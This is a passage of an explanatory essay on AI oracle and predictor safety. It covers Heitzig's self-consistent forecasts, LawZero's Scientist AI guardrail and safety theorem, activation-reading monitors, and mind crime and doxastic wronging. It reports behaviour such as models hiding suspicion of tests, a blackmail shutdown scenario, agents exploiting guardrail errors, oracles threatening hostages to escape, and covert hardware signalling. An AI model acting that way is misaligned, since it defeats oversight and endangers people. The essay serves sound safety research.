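Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question itself, which is how likely an event would be if nobody learned the answer. Anyone who asks this and reads the answer knows that the assumption is false, and knew when asking that it would be. If the event depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation other than the one the reader is in. Heitzig also aims the objection at LawZero, which suggests such questions in the non-technical overview of its proposed predictor.

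The objection seems correct for someone who wants to plan around a forecast. An investor deciding how much to put into the start-up needs to know its chances once investors have seen the forecast. But sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody reacted. The driver wants the alarm to predict a crash that would happen without braking, because an alarm that took the braking into account would stay silent.

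Krueger and colleagues mention a set of medical records in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who relied on that low figure might treat the next such patient less aggressively and harm them. The doctor needs to know the risk under less treatment, which is a counterfactual. So Heitzig's objection shows that a counterfactual answer is a poor substitute for a forecast, but such an answer can still be useful. When the answer barely affects events, the world in which someone reads it is almost the same as the world in which no one does, so the dispute hardly matters.

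In LawZero's more recent technical paper, Bengio and colleagues also deal with answers that people will read. They require their predictor to answer questions such as "What is the chance of success if the system releases the answer 0.9?" The scaffold can use these questions to look for a self-consistent answer, one that would still be correct after its release. If it finds several, it must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If it finds none, it can release the number that comes closest to being self-consistent.

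Heitzig thinks a capable system might learn to exploit even an audited choice, and so would rather give it no choice.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

In Heitzig's proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Requiring only that people's reaction to the set produces a probability inside it is not enough to determine which set to report, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both qualify. These two sets have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set to report, and choosing between them is the original problem again. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies, but it gives the founder no information.

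Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition. Someone who receives a set may narrow it down. Told "0.1 to 0.4", for example, the founder might settle on 0.3 and act on that. Let f(C′) be the chance of success if people act on the set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

This means that however people narrow the answer down, the resulting probability is still in the set, and each value in the set results from some way of narrowing it. The oracle should report the smallest set that meets this condition.

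To find that set, the oracle starts with no answer. If it stays silent, the start-up's chance is 0.4, so the set must include 0.4. If people act on 0.4, the chance becomes 0.31, so the set must include that too. People might then act on 0.31 alone or on both numbers together, and each possibility may add another value. The oracle keeps adding values, including any that the process approaches as a limit, until nothing new appears. Any acceptable set must contain all these values, so the result is the smallest acceptable set.

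Heitzig proves that a smallest self-consistent set always exists and is never empty. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because allowing a larger set of answers can only enlarge the set of possible reactions. If the answer has no influence on the event, the smallest set contains just one ordinary probability. It covers everything from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set is self-consistent, so an answer that wide would at least mean that the question is that open.

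These guarantees require few assumptions about people, but the oracle must be able to estimate the reaction to every set it might announce. Heitzig also assumes that small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the reaction, which guarantees that the step-by-step method reaches the smallest set. He shows how a computer can round the sets so that the search ends after a limited number of steps, with a known loss of precision.

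The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges and two more assumptions also hold. A higher forecast must never lower the chance of the event, and announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. The oracle then reports the range between the event's chance if it gives no answer and the self-consistent value that repeated forecasts starting from that chance would reach. For the start-up, this would be 0.1 to 0.4.

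In Heitzig's full example, the founder finds ambiguity unsettling, which violates the last assumption. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered separate points up to 0.40. It does not include 0.8 or 0.9, because forecasts that begin at 0.4 never climb past the precarious value of 0.8. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-consistent number, which gives 0.10 to 0.90 for the start-up.

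Neither answer is ideal for the founder. The smaller set leaves out the fact that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. The larger one includes that possibility but is so wide that she could hardly plan around it, although she would be right to infer from its width that much depends on what people believe. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designers still have to choose. But they choose once, before anyone asks a question, which gives a capable system much less room to steer events than a new choice for each answer would.

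Estimating the reactions is a harder problem. Only the answer that the oracle announces is tested against events. Its estimates for the other sets are guesses about what people would have done, and Heitzig's list of open questions includes how to make them. The theorems take these estimates as given, so if a predictor skewed them, the search would follow its rule perfectly and still produce a skewed set.

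There is also a case for keeping some choice over which forecast to issue. Suppose that without a forecast, customers would have a 70% chance of starting a run on the bank. If their reactions satisfy Heitzig's simplifying assumptions, his rule gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9, which would probably make the run more likely. An audited rule that selects the least harmful self-consistent forecast would give 0.1, which would also prove accurate. Most people would want the newspaper to print 0.1. But that rule requires somebody to decide in advance which outcomes count as harmful, and the forecasting system would then be openly steering events.

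## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a system that reports its beliefs and has no goals. Its designers, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, rely more on training than on confining a system that may have goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a way to train a predictor that is very unlikely to acquire goals. They call such a predictor disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

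### Predicting agents without being one

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a World Cup footballer to show how predicting differs from steering. Suppose a Brazil player has to forecast the result of his own match. He can ensure his forecast is accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A disinterested predictor might know just as much about the match, and even that its forecast would discourage the team. It would report that effect if asked, but would not choose its forecast because of it.

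In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this ideal to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. A very good simulator of those laws would predict what people do, including people who scheme, without scheming itself.

Bengio and his colleagues think today's language models acquire goals in two ways. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and people write because they want things. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which encourages flattery. Bengio and his colleagues call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Their design changes the training data to address imitation and the training signal to address flattery.

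### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites every source text as a true statement. If a web page contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the text becomes a record that this claim appeared on that page on a certain date. The record is true even though the claim is false. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it becomes a record that a certain person said "Hello!"

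The Scientist AI's training data presents only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts, using a different syntax for them. Everything else is a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat." An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat it, while the Scientist AI should mostly learn more about the people who write such things.

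The two kinds of syntax also let a user ask either what a chemist would say about a compound or whether the compound is toxic. The second question should get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of a chemist.

Very few sentences would qualify as plain facts, so the system might never learn to use the factual syntax outside science and mathematics. The designers address this by training it to explain what people say. For each record of someone claiming X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation and give it a probability. Statisticians call such an unobserved explanation a latent variable. If a compound really is toxic, that one fact helps to explain laboratory reports, warning labels and complaints in several languages. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect facts to play a central part in the system's explanations, though they present this as an assumption to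 test. The assumption seems weakest for popular errors, because one old rumour can also explain thousands of repetitions.

### The predictor and the explainer

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning gives every theory a starting probability, called a prior, and then raises the probability of theories that fit the data well. The posterior is the set of probabilities that results. In this design the prior favours theories with short descriptions. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

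P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the set of n records. Nobody can calculate this exactly for all possible theories, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. The training score, or loss, is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

Suppose that two theories of a lung disease remain after the evidence is in, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Under the first, a drug has a 0.9 chance of working, and under the second it has a 0.2 chance. The right answer is

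0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

A human scientist might want to run an experiment to settle which of two theories is correct. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Scientist AI would average over both, since it has no drive to resolve its uncertainty by intervening in the world.

The network can answer at once, as a person does by intuition, but quick answers may contradict each other. A second component, the explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, such as the two theories above. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of the answer given each one, and the system averages the results using the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that violates this law gives answers that depend on how someone breaks the question down.

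Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the explainer the generator, argue that it need not be trustworthy. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral predictor judges every step, much as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof. The argument works best if the predictor is perfectly coherent, because it then gives the same answer however the question is broken down. With an imperfect predictor, the explainer could shift the answer by choosing which considerations to raise, so incoherence would be a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem.

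In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also argued that more computing power should make this kind of system safer, because it brings the network closer to a single correct target. They contrasted this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But the target is the best conclusion from the data, and that conclusion may still be wrong.

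### A training signal that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance means that the effects of a system's outputs on the world never influence how training adjusts the system. The network learns only from a fixed set of records. Developers may not reward it for pleasing users or bringing about good events, or choose between saved versions by how well they predicted after release. The last rule matters because, in the earlier simulations of a news site, replacing weak programs with copies of successful ones was enough to introduce steering. Bengio would also forbid training on errors the system predicts it will make in future, because it could reduce those errors by influencing people now.

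Developers can still record what happened after a release and include it in the data for a later model, but they would have to avoid favouring designs whose answers had welcome effects. That may be hard for any organisation with customers, because a company that drops an unpopular model and keeps a popular one is selecting models by their consequences, even if its training code does not.

The predictor is allowed to forecast the consequences of its own answers. In 2025 the designers suggested asking it for predictions about an imagined world that the AI did not affect. In the newer design, the scaffold asks about the effects of releasing a particular answer. The predictor treats that release as set from outside, so it can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Heitzig notes that when several answers would each come true, the scaffold, not the predictor, chooses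 between them.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Training is invariant if swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while keeping the past fixed, never changes how training affects the predictor. This means that training does not favour any of these futures over another.

In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance of an upward move, and any chance it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 would announce 3/4 whenever the number was below 10, including at 5 and at −5. But swapping up and down turns 5 into −5, so an invariant predictor that announces 3/4 at 5 must announce 1/4 at −5. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 10 from both values.

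The predictor could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection covers only goals that break some symmetry between futures, and the paper does not work out how many useful symmetries a realistic world would have. The requirement also applies to the training process as a whole, so individual predictors produced during training may violate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement would be difficult to verify from a system's answers.

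### One dangerous question

In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks about a recipe, and the claim to be assessed is that steps X, Y and Z will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor has learned from records of chemistry papers, measurements and perhaps some boastful forum posts. The explainer might generate the hypothesis that step Y would destroy the product of step X, and the predictor would estimate how likely that is. The system arrives at a 55% chance that the recipe works.

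Before showing this number, the scaffold makes the comparison described earlier, between the chance of a harmful event, H, if the user sees the 55% and its chance if the user sees no prediction. The designers have to specify H in advance. In LawZero's example the first probability is 30%. Suppose the second is 1%. The guardrail compares them using log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

added risk = logit(0.30) − logit(0.01) ≈ 3.75.

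Showing the answer would therefore multiply the odds of harm by about 42. If the designers had set the limit at a doubling of the odds (0.69 on this scale), the system would return "noprediction." A question about whether it will rain in Montreal on New Year's Day would pass easily.

A refusal can reveal information, although the guardrail is designed on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. If the system reports that bad recipes will fail but refuses to answer about good ones, a user who asks about many recipes could infer which ones work. Small risks can also compound, so ten answers that each almost doubled the odds of harm could together raise them nearly a thousandfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must separately check or assume that the guardrail is adequate over a series of answers.

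For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further limits. Users could ask questions only in the factual syntax, and they could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position. LawZero also expects common tricks to work less well, because the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero says this needs more study.

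### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument begins with harm that nobody causes by chance. To cause it, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many related questions, or by a huge amount on a few, so that the guardrail kept letting harmful answers through. Bengio compares this to winning the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

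Bengio and colleagues give a similar example in which the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users would require the predictor to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

Training starts from a random network, which has no coherent plan. Ordinary training can still produce something very rare, such as a strong Go program, because each win is a signal of progress. Under consequence invariance, a predictor gets no such signal for moving towards a harmful plan, so training would have to find one by accident while improving accuracy.

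The chatbot example assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. According to the paper, its theorem does not make this assumption. A single flaw, such as underestimating the harm in anything phrased kindly, could produce all 10,000 errors. If even one starting predictor in a million had that flaw, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training might even favour the flaw if kind replies in the data were nearly always harmless.

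### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. This separates two questions: how accurate training makes a predictor, and whether training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones of similar accuracy. The result is

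chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

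Most of the argument is in the assumptions. The proof is short, because the overall chance is an average over the bands and the chance within each band is at most C × R.

| Assumption | Why the safety case needs it |
|---|---|
| Training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by no more than C, and never reaches predictors that were impossible at the start | The proof uses this directly |
| Dangerous predictors are extremely rare in every band at the start | Without this, R is too large for the limit to be reassuring |
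| Training never responds to the consequences of answers | This is the main reason to expect C to be small |
| The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has selected them to steer events | Otherwise the posterior itself could be a dangerous target |
| A perfect predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a whole series of answers | Otherwise training could succeed completely and still end in danger |

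Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot generate a few thousand and count the dangerous ones among the accurate ones. They could instead train many predictors and search for dangerous ones that are about as accurate as the rest. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

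An appendix to the paper gives a mathematical reason for optimism. A predictor can answer an astronomically large number of questions, while a harmful plan depends on a much smaller set of errors. With that many dimensions, the required pattern of errors can become exponentially rare. But the appendix notes that this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the training score. The paper also offers a fallback for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, so it will eventually be safe if the posterior is. This argument gives no protection before the predictor gets close to the posterior.

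### What the safety case leaves out

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says the argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also leaves out groups of interacting predictors and attacks that corrupt the training data. It measures danger by the posterior rather than the truth, so a predictor can recommend a poisonous new chemical and still count as safe if the data contain no sign that the chemical is poisonous.

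The announcement also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for hidden goals, because a predictor that must answer accurately has less room to deceive. But it is not true of misuse, because if the guardrail fails on the toxin question, an accurate answer leaves the user better off, and everyone else worse off, than an inaccurate one would.

### Whether agency could emerge anyway

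A network trained only to predict might still develop an internal process that pursues a goal and answers honestly until a lie would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations, where people could find it, or distort the predictions and raise the loss. But one lie in ten million answers would barely change the average loss. The design therefore requires that questions about harm get a guaranteed share of the weight in training, and otherwise relies on the claim that predictors with such a hidden process are rare.

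A network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Bengio does not claim to solve this problem. He imagines sorting the predictor's answers into "true," "false" and "unknown." He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers will be trustworthy, though it may answer "unknown" to questions it could have worked out. A guardrail can still work despite this limitation if it blocks any action that the predictor cannot confidently classify as safe.

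Bengio told an audience member that the hardest part of the programme might be the meanings of the latent variables. "This action causes harm" is only a string of words to the network, and it could gradually come to stand for something else, such as "people would complain about this action." Every probability might then be accurate for the wrong statement. He thinks this should not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested comparing how the system uses words with how an ordinary language model uses them.

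### The unfinished data pipeline

The design depends almost entirely on contextualization, but the 2026 paper describes what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. Even deciding what counts as a fact is difficult. LawZero's plain-language account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, while the technical paper treats published scientific theories as claims that somebody made. Treating theories as claims is safer, but it leaves the predictor fewer facts to learn from.

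Someone could also plant false records, and a questioner at Bengio's talk worried that an adversary who knew about the process could exploit it. Bengio answered that the factual syntax would be reserved for data whose truth the developers knew, so a planted web page would only show that the page existed. This should help against ordinary lies. It would not help against an attacker who corrupted the labeling process, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

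### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carries out the most promising one with the same tool calls as any other AI assistant. The paper accepts this and says that a system can be agentic even when the predictor inside it is not.

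The designers reply that the goal would then sit in ordinary code that people can read, rather than in a network that nobody fully understands. Another difference is that an agent with a goal will change its answers if people try to stop it, while an honest predictor gives the same estimate however they plan to use it. Neither point helps if the programmer has bad goals or describes good ones badly.

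A guardrail that watches a separate, untrusted agent faces a harder version of this problem. The safety argument relies on the predictor being unlikely to make many coordinated errors by itself, but an agent can search for the predictor's errors and coordinate its actions to exploit them. If the guardrail missed one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tried a million harmful plans would get about 100 through. Bengio said in his talk that developers would have to design agents that do not exploit the guardrail, and that he had plans for doing so. This gap seems to me more serious than the chance that the predictor will start scheming, because LawZero intends to use the predictor first to guard other companies' agents.

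### Tests and adoption by late 2026

By late 2026 LawZero had published a theoretical safety case but no test of a fully trained Scientist AI predictor. The paper proposes several experiments, including asking the same question in factual and in "someone said" form, or in different languages, to see whether the answers differ as they should. Another is to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data. That would give some evidence about the method, although the finished predictor is supposed to be trained from scratch.

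One study on LawZero's list of experimental work found that existing language models can recognise when researchers randomly switch off parts of their internal activity, a technique used in training, or add random noise to it. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained, which would matter for any safety test that a model could pass by deliberately behaving well. The study does not show that a disinterested predictor works.

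*Latent Coherence* examines whether leading language models already satisfy the law of total probability without the special training. Earlier researchers had found that language models break simpler rules of probability, including the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A model that passed such tests could still have goals, because a careful liar can also be consistent.

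LawZero also has to persuade companies that are competing to sell agents to adopt its guardrail. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that the guardrail will help only if AI developers and their customers use it. LawZero is therefore starting with a version that companies can attach to the models they already have. It hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Adding a guardrail is easier for a company than giving up agents, though every check takes time and computing power, and each blocked action may annoy a customer. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026.

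## Effects of internal states that are never reported

An AI computes far more than it displays. A language model computes billions of internal numbers for every word it produces. LawZero's guardrail replaces some finished answers with "no prediction," and a counterfactual oracle sometimes produces an answer that nobody reads. Unreported computation can still affect the world through the machine's hardware, or through people who look inside it. Some philosophers think it could also be morally wrong in itself, even if it affects nothing outside the machine.

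### A circuit that became a radio

Every computation uses hardware and electricity, and any emissions from generating that electricity are the same whether or not anyone sees the result. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Hardware can also do things that nobody planned, as Bird and Layzell showed in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, a part that stores charge. Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in many ways. An evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings by running many candidate circuits on the real board, scoring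 them, and breeding new ones from the best.

Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a circuit, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Scoring took only two thousandths of a second, and the signals stayed stable for that long. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

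Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost power. After the researchers reloaded them, these circuits worked with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order.

Nobody could have predicted the radio from a list of the parts, and someone who lists a boxed AI's channels by reading its design could likewise miss one. But the circuit only received signals. The search found it because the scoring took place on physical hardware, where every transistor was free to behave in unconventional ways. Engineers design digital chips to prevent such behaviour by forcing each signal to settle at high or low, so that small disturbances make no difference. A neural network's training normally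 depends on numbers that would come out much the same on any working chip, so it is unlikely to favour a network that exploits stray radio waves. Similarly, Bird and Layzell think a simulation practically cannot produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer has already decided which influences exist.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of risk from systems that engineers optimise directly on hardware than from chatbots. A capable system with goals could also pose a risk, since security researchers have shown that software can send covert signals by varying a computer's physical emissions.

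### When somebody reads the internal state

A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. They carry information that may never appear in the answer, but people can't read them directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns them into sentences.

The tool uses three copies of the same model. The first is frozen and supplies the activations. The second learns to describe an activation in words, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description must have captured the activation's content if it allows an accurate reconstruction. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to finish, the tool showed that the model had planned to end on "rabbit" before it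 reached that word.

The method has also found suspicions that models did not express. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and gets information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs where the model behaved well and never mentioned a test, the method's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the method found signs of unspoken suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Such a belief could cause harm, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test might pass and then be released to customers.

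Developers increasingly need such tools because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of its models, has turned towards immediate safety work. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

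A monitor of this kind is an output channel. Suppose the hospital's oracle displays only the chance that a drug will work for a patient, but a tool reading its activations reports that the oracle believes he is lying about his drinking. If a nurse sees the report and changes his treatment, the belief has affected him just as it would have if the oracle had displayed it. The example is plausible, since Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their tool can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context.

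The nurse could also be acting on a belief that the oracle never had. Anthropic warns that its tool sometimes invents things, and in one case it described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when nothing like that appeared. Researchers can catch that error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way, so they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. A hospital that acted on single alerts would lose that protection.

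An AI probably has less control over its activations than over its words, since training normally rewards the words. A monitor's reports are therefore more like measurements than like an oracle's answers. That could change if developers trained a model to pass the monitor's checks, or repeatedly kept whichever version set off the fewest alarms. Training would then favour internal states that look harmless, whether or not they are. A developer who wants consequence invariance would have to treat the monitor's reports as outputs too, and keep people's reactions to them out of training.

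It is still worth looking for internal states that a model doesn't report. Anthropic trained a small model to have a hidden motivation, then had automated investigators try to find it without access to the training data that caused it. The investigators found it 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

### Simulated people

Suppose an oracle predicts how a patient will react to a painful treatment by simulating the patient's brain in detail, and displays only a number. If the simulation was conscious, the simulated patient may have suffered without the doctor knowing.

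In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated people to learn about human psychology and destroys them when they are no longer useful, as scientists often kill laboratory rats after an experiment. He calls this kind of harm mind crime. An AI could commit it without being cruel, just to make accurate predictions.

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an oracle with moral worth could create other beings that also have it, as simulations, subroutines or copies of itself, and that the world could become much worse if those beings were badly treated. The oracle might also use them as hostages, threatening to torture them unless people set it free. A narrow output channel would help against this threat, because a machine that can display only a number cannot explain what it is threatening to do, but it would not protect these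 beings from mistreatment.

The worry depends on some large assumptions about consciousness. The most important is computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough to produce consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of it by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so the person behaves exactly as before. If consciousness needed living cells, it would fade or vanish during the replacement, while the person went on sincerely saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers found this very hard to believe.

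John Searle, the best-known critic of functionalism, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to be a real one. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. They disagree about whether simulated pain would be real pain, and nobody has found an experiment that would settle the question. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, reject functionalism for a different reason. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain.

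The simulation would also have to be detailed enough in the relevant ways and capable of suffering. Most predictions don't require such a simulation. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a bank run from earlier bank runs, and a novelist can work out what a grieving widow would say without creating a mind that grieves. Mind crime becomes a practical worry only if a machine is so powerful, and its questions so hard, that closely simulating a person is the best way to answer them.

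This danger also applies to a predictor without goals. Bengio's ideal predictor resembles a simulator of the laws of physics, and a functionalist would say that a simulator that simulated a person in enough detail contained that person. Some remedies for other dangers could make this one worse. Heitzig's oracle, for instance, has to estimate how the founder of a start-up would react to every set of probabilities it might announce, and a very capable machine might do that by simulating her repeatedly.

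Even someone who doubts functionalism may worry about how many simulations could suffer. If the theory has a 1% chance of being true, and a machine runs a billion simulations that would suffer if it is, the expected number of victims is ten million. This average is misleading because all the simulations depend on the same theory. Most likely none of them suffer, but there is a 1% chance that all billion do. People who agree on those odds could still disagree about how much accuracy to give up to reduce the risk.

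In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that would clear a computation only when it was definitely not a person. The test could wrongly flag any number of harmless programs, so its designers would not have to know exactly what consciousness is. They would still have to find some property that every conscious computation has, and philosophers don't agree on one.

### Beliefs that wrong

Some philosophers argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, which they call doxastic wronging. Basu and Schroeder's *Doxastic Wronging* (2018) starts from the Book of Common Prayer, in which the congregation confesses to sinning "in thought, word, and deed."

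The main example in "Doxastic Wronging" is Mark, who has been sober for eight months. Somebody spills wine on his sleeve at a reception, and when he gets home his partner smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Her evidence is good, but Mark might still feel that she owes him an apology for believing it, not just for the look on her face.

Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it never affects them. In one example, a racist hermit finds a discarded university newsletter and concludes from a photograph of a man named Sanjeev that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has just cooked curry, so the belief is true, but he will never learn of it or be affected by it. Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him, and compares the case to an affair that a partner never discovers. The comparison shows that people can be wronged without knowing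 it, but an affair is something a person does, so it is weaker support for the idea that a thought alone can wrong someone.

Basu's explanation draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished being involved with people from observing them as things to predict and manage. Her example of an observer is Sherlock Holmes, who insults the young Watson by deducing almost everything about him correctly, including his fondness for custard tarts. On this account, accuracy does not fully excuse Holmes, because his fault is looking at a person as an astronomer looks at a planet.

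*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) defends a similar view but explains why it is puzzling. Whether a belief would hurt Mark has no bearing on whether it is true, so it seems the wrong kind of reason for or against believing it. And if his partner should simply follow the evidence, morality seems irrelevant to what they should believe.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, accept that the examples are moving but locate the wrong in something close to the belief rather than in the belief itself. The partner may have owed Mark a chance to explain, and a racist attitude may be wrong whatever beliefs it produces. This view explains the hermit's case well. If he had found Sanjeev's dated shopping list for a curry instead of a photograph, he could have reached the same conclusion, and hardly anyone would think he had wronged Sanjeev.

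They also have an objection about probabilities. Basu and Schroeder hold that a belief that wrongs someone is always unjustified, partly because a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are high. But suppose Mark's partner never quite believes that he is drinking, and only raises her estimate of the chance from 0.1 to 0.8. He would be almost as hurt, yet a higher standard for belief does not explain what she did wrong, and it is hard to see how she could have a duty to stay at 0.1 after smelling the wine.

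*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but probabilities cannot, because forming a belief closes a question that adjusting a probability leaves open. This difference seems real, though it might not comfort Mark much.

### Whether a machine's belief could wrong anyone

The dispute about probabilities matters for AI because many systems output only probabilities. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that COMPAS's predictions might be a form of doxastic wronging, in addition to any unfair sentences they lead to.

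If only settled beliefs can wrong people, a predictor like LawZero's would not wrong anyone, because it gives only a probability and never settles on a belief. A separate rule has to turn that probability into a yes or no, such as a court's rule that denies bail to everyone who scores above 0.7. But that rule is the court's decision, and it harms people in the ordinary way, by keeping them in jail.

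If probabilities can wrong people too, an honest predictor would do so constantly. Basu describes a conference dinner at which a guest mistakes a brown-skinned philosopher for a waiter. Suppose nine of the ten brown-skinned people in the room are waiters. To fit the evidence, a predictor that knew only this would have to assign a 0.9 probability to her being a waiter, which is the kind of thinking she resents. Basu accepts that people sometimes permit or even invite others to treat them as objects of prediction, as a patient does by asking for a prognosis, but the philosopher has not done so.

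It is also doubtful that a machine owes anybody anything. Basu is inclined to agree that if Holmes could not relate to people in any other way, his obligations to them would be weaker. A program with no relationships would presumably have weaker obligations still, and it lacks the accountability that some philosophers require even for assertion. The complaint makes more sense against the people who choose the program's training data, or who look at defendants only through its scores. Enoch and Spectre could agree with much of that, because those are things people do. The remaining claim, that an unread number in a computer wrongs someone by itself, depends on three disputed assumptions, which are that machines have beliefs, that they have duties, and that beliefs can wrong people. It is therefore a weak reason to worry about a confined AI.

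### What an output restriction leaves in place

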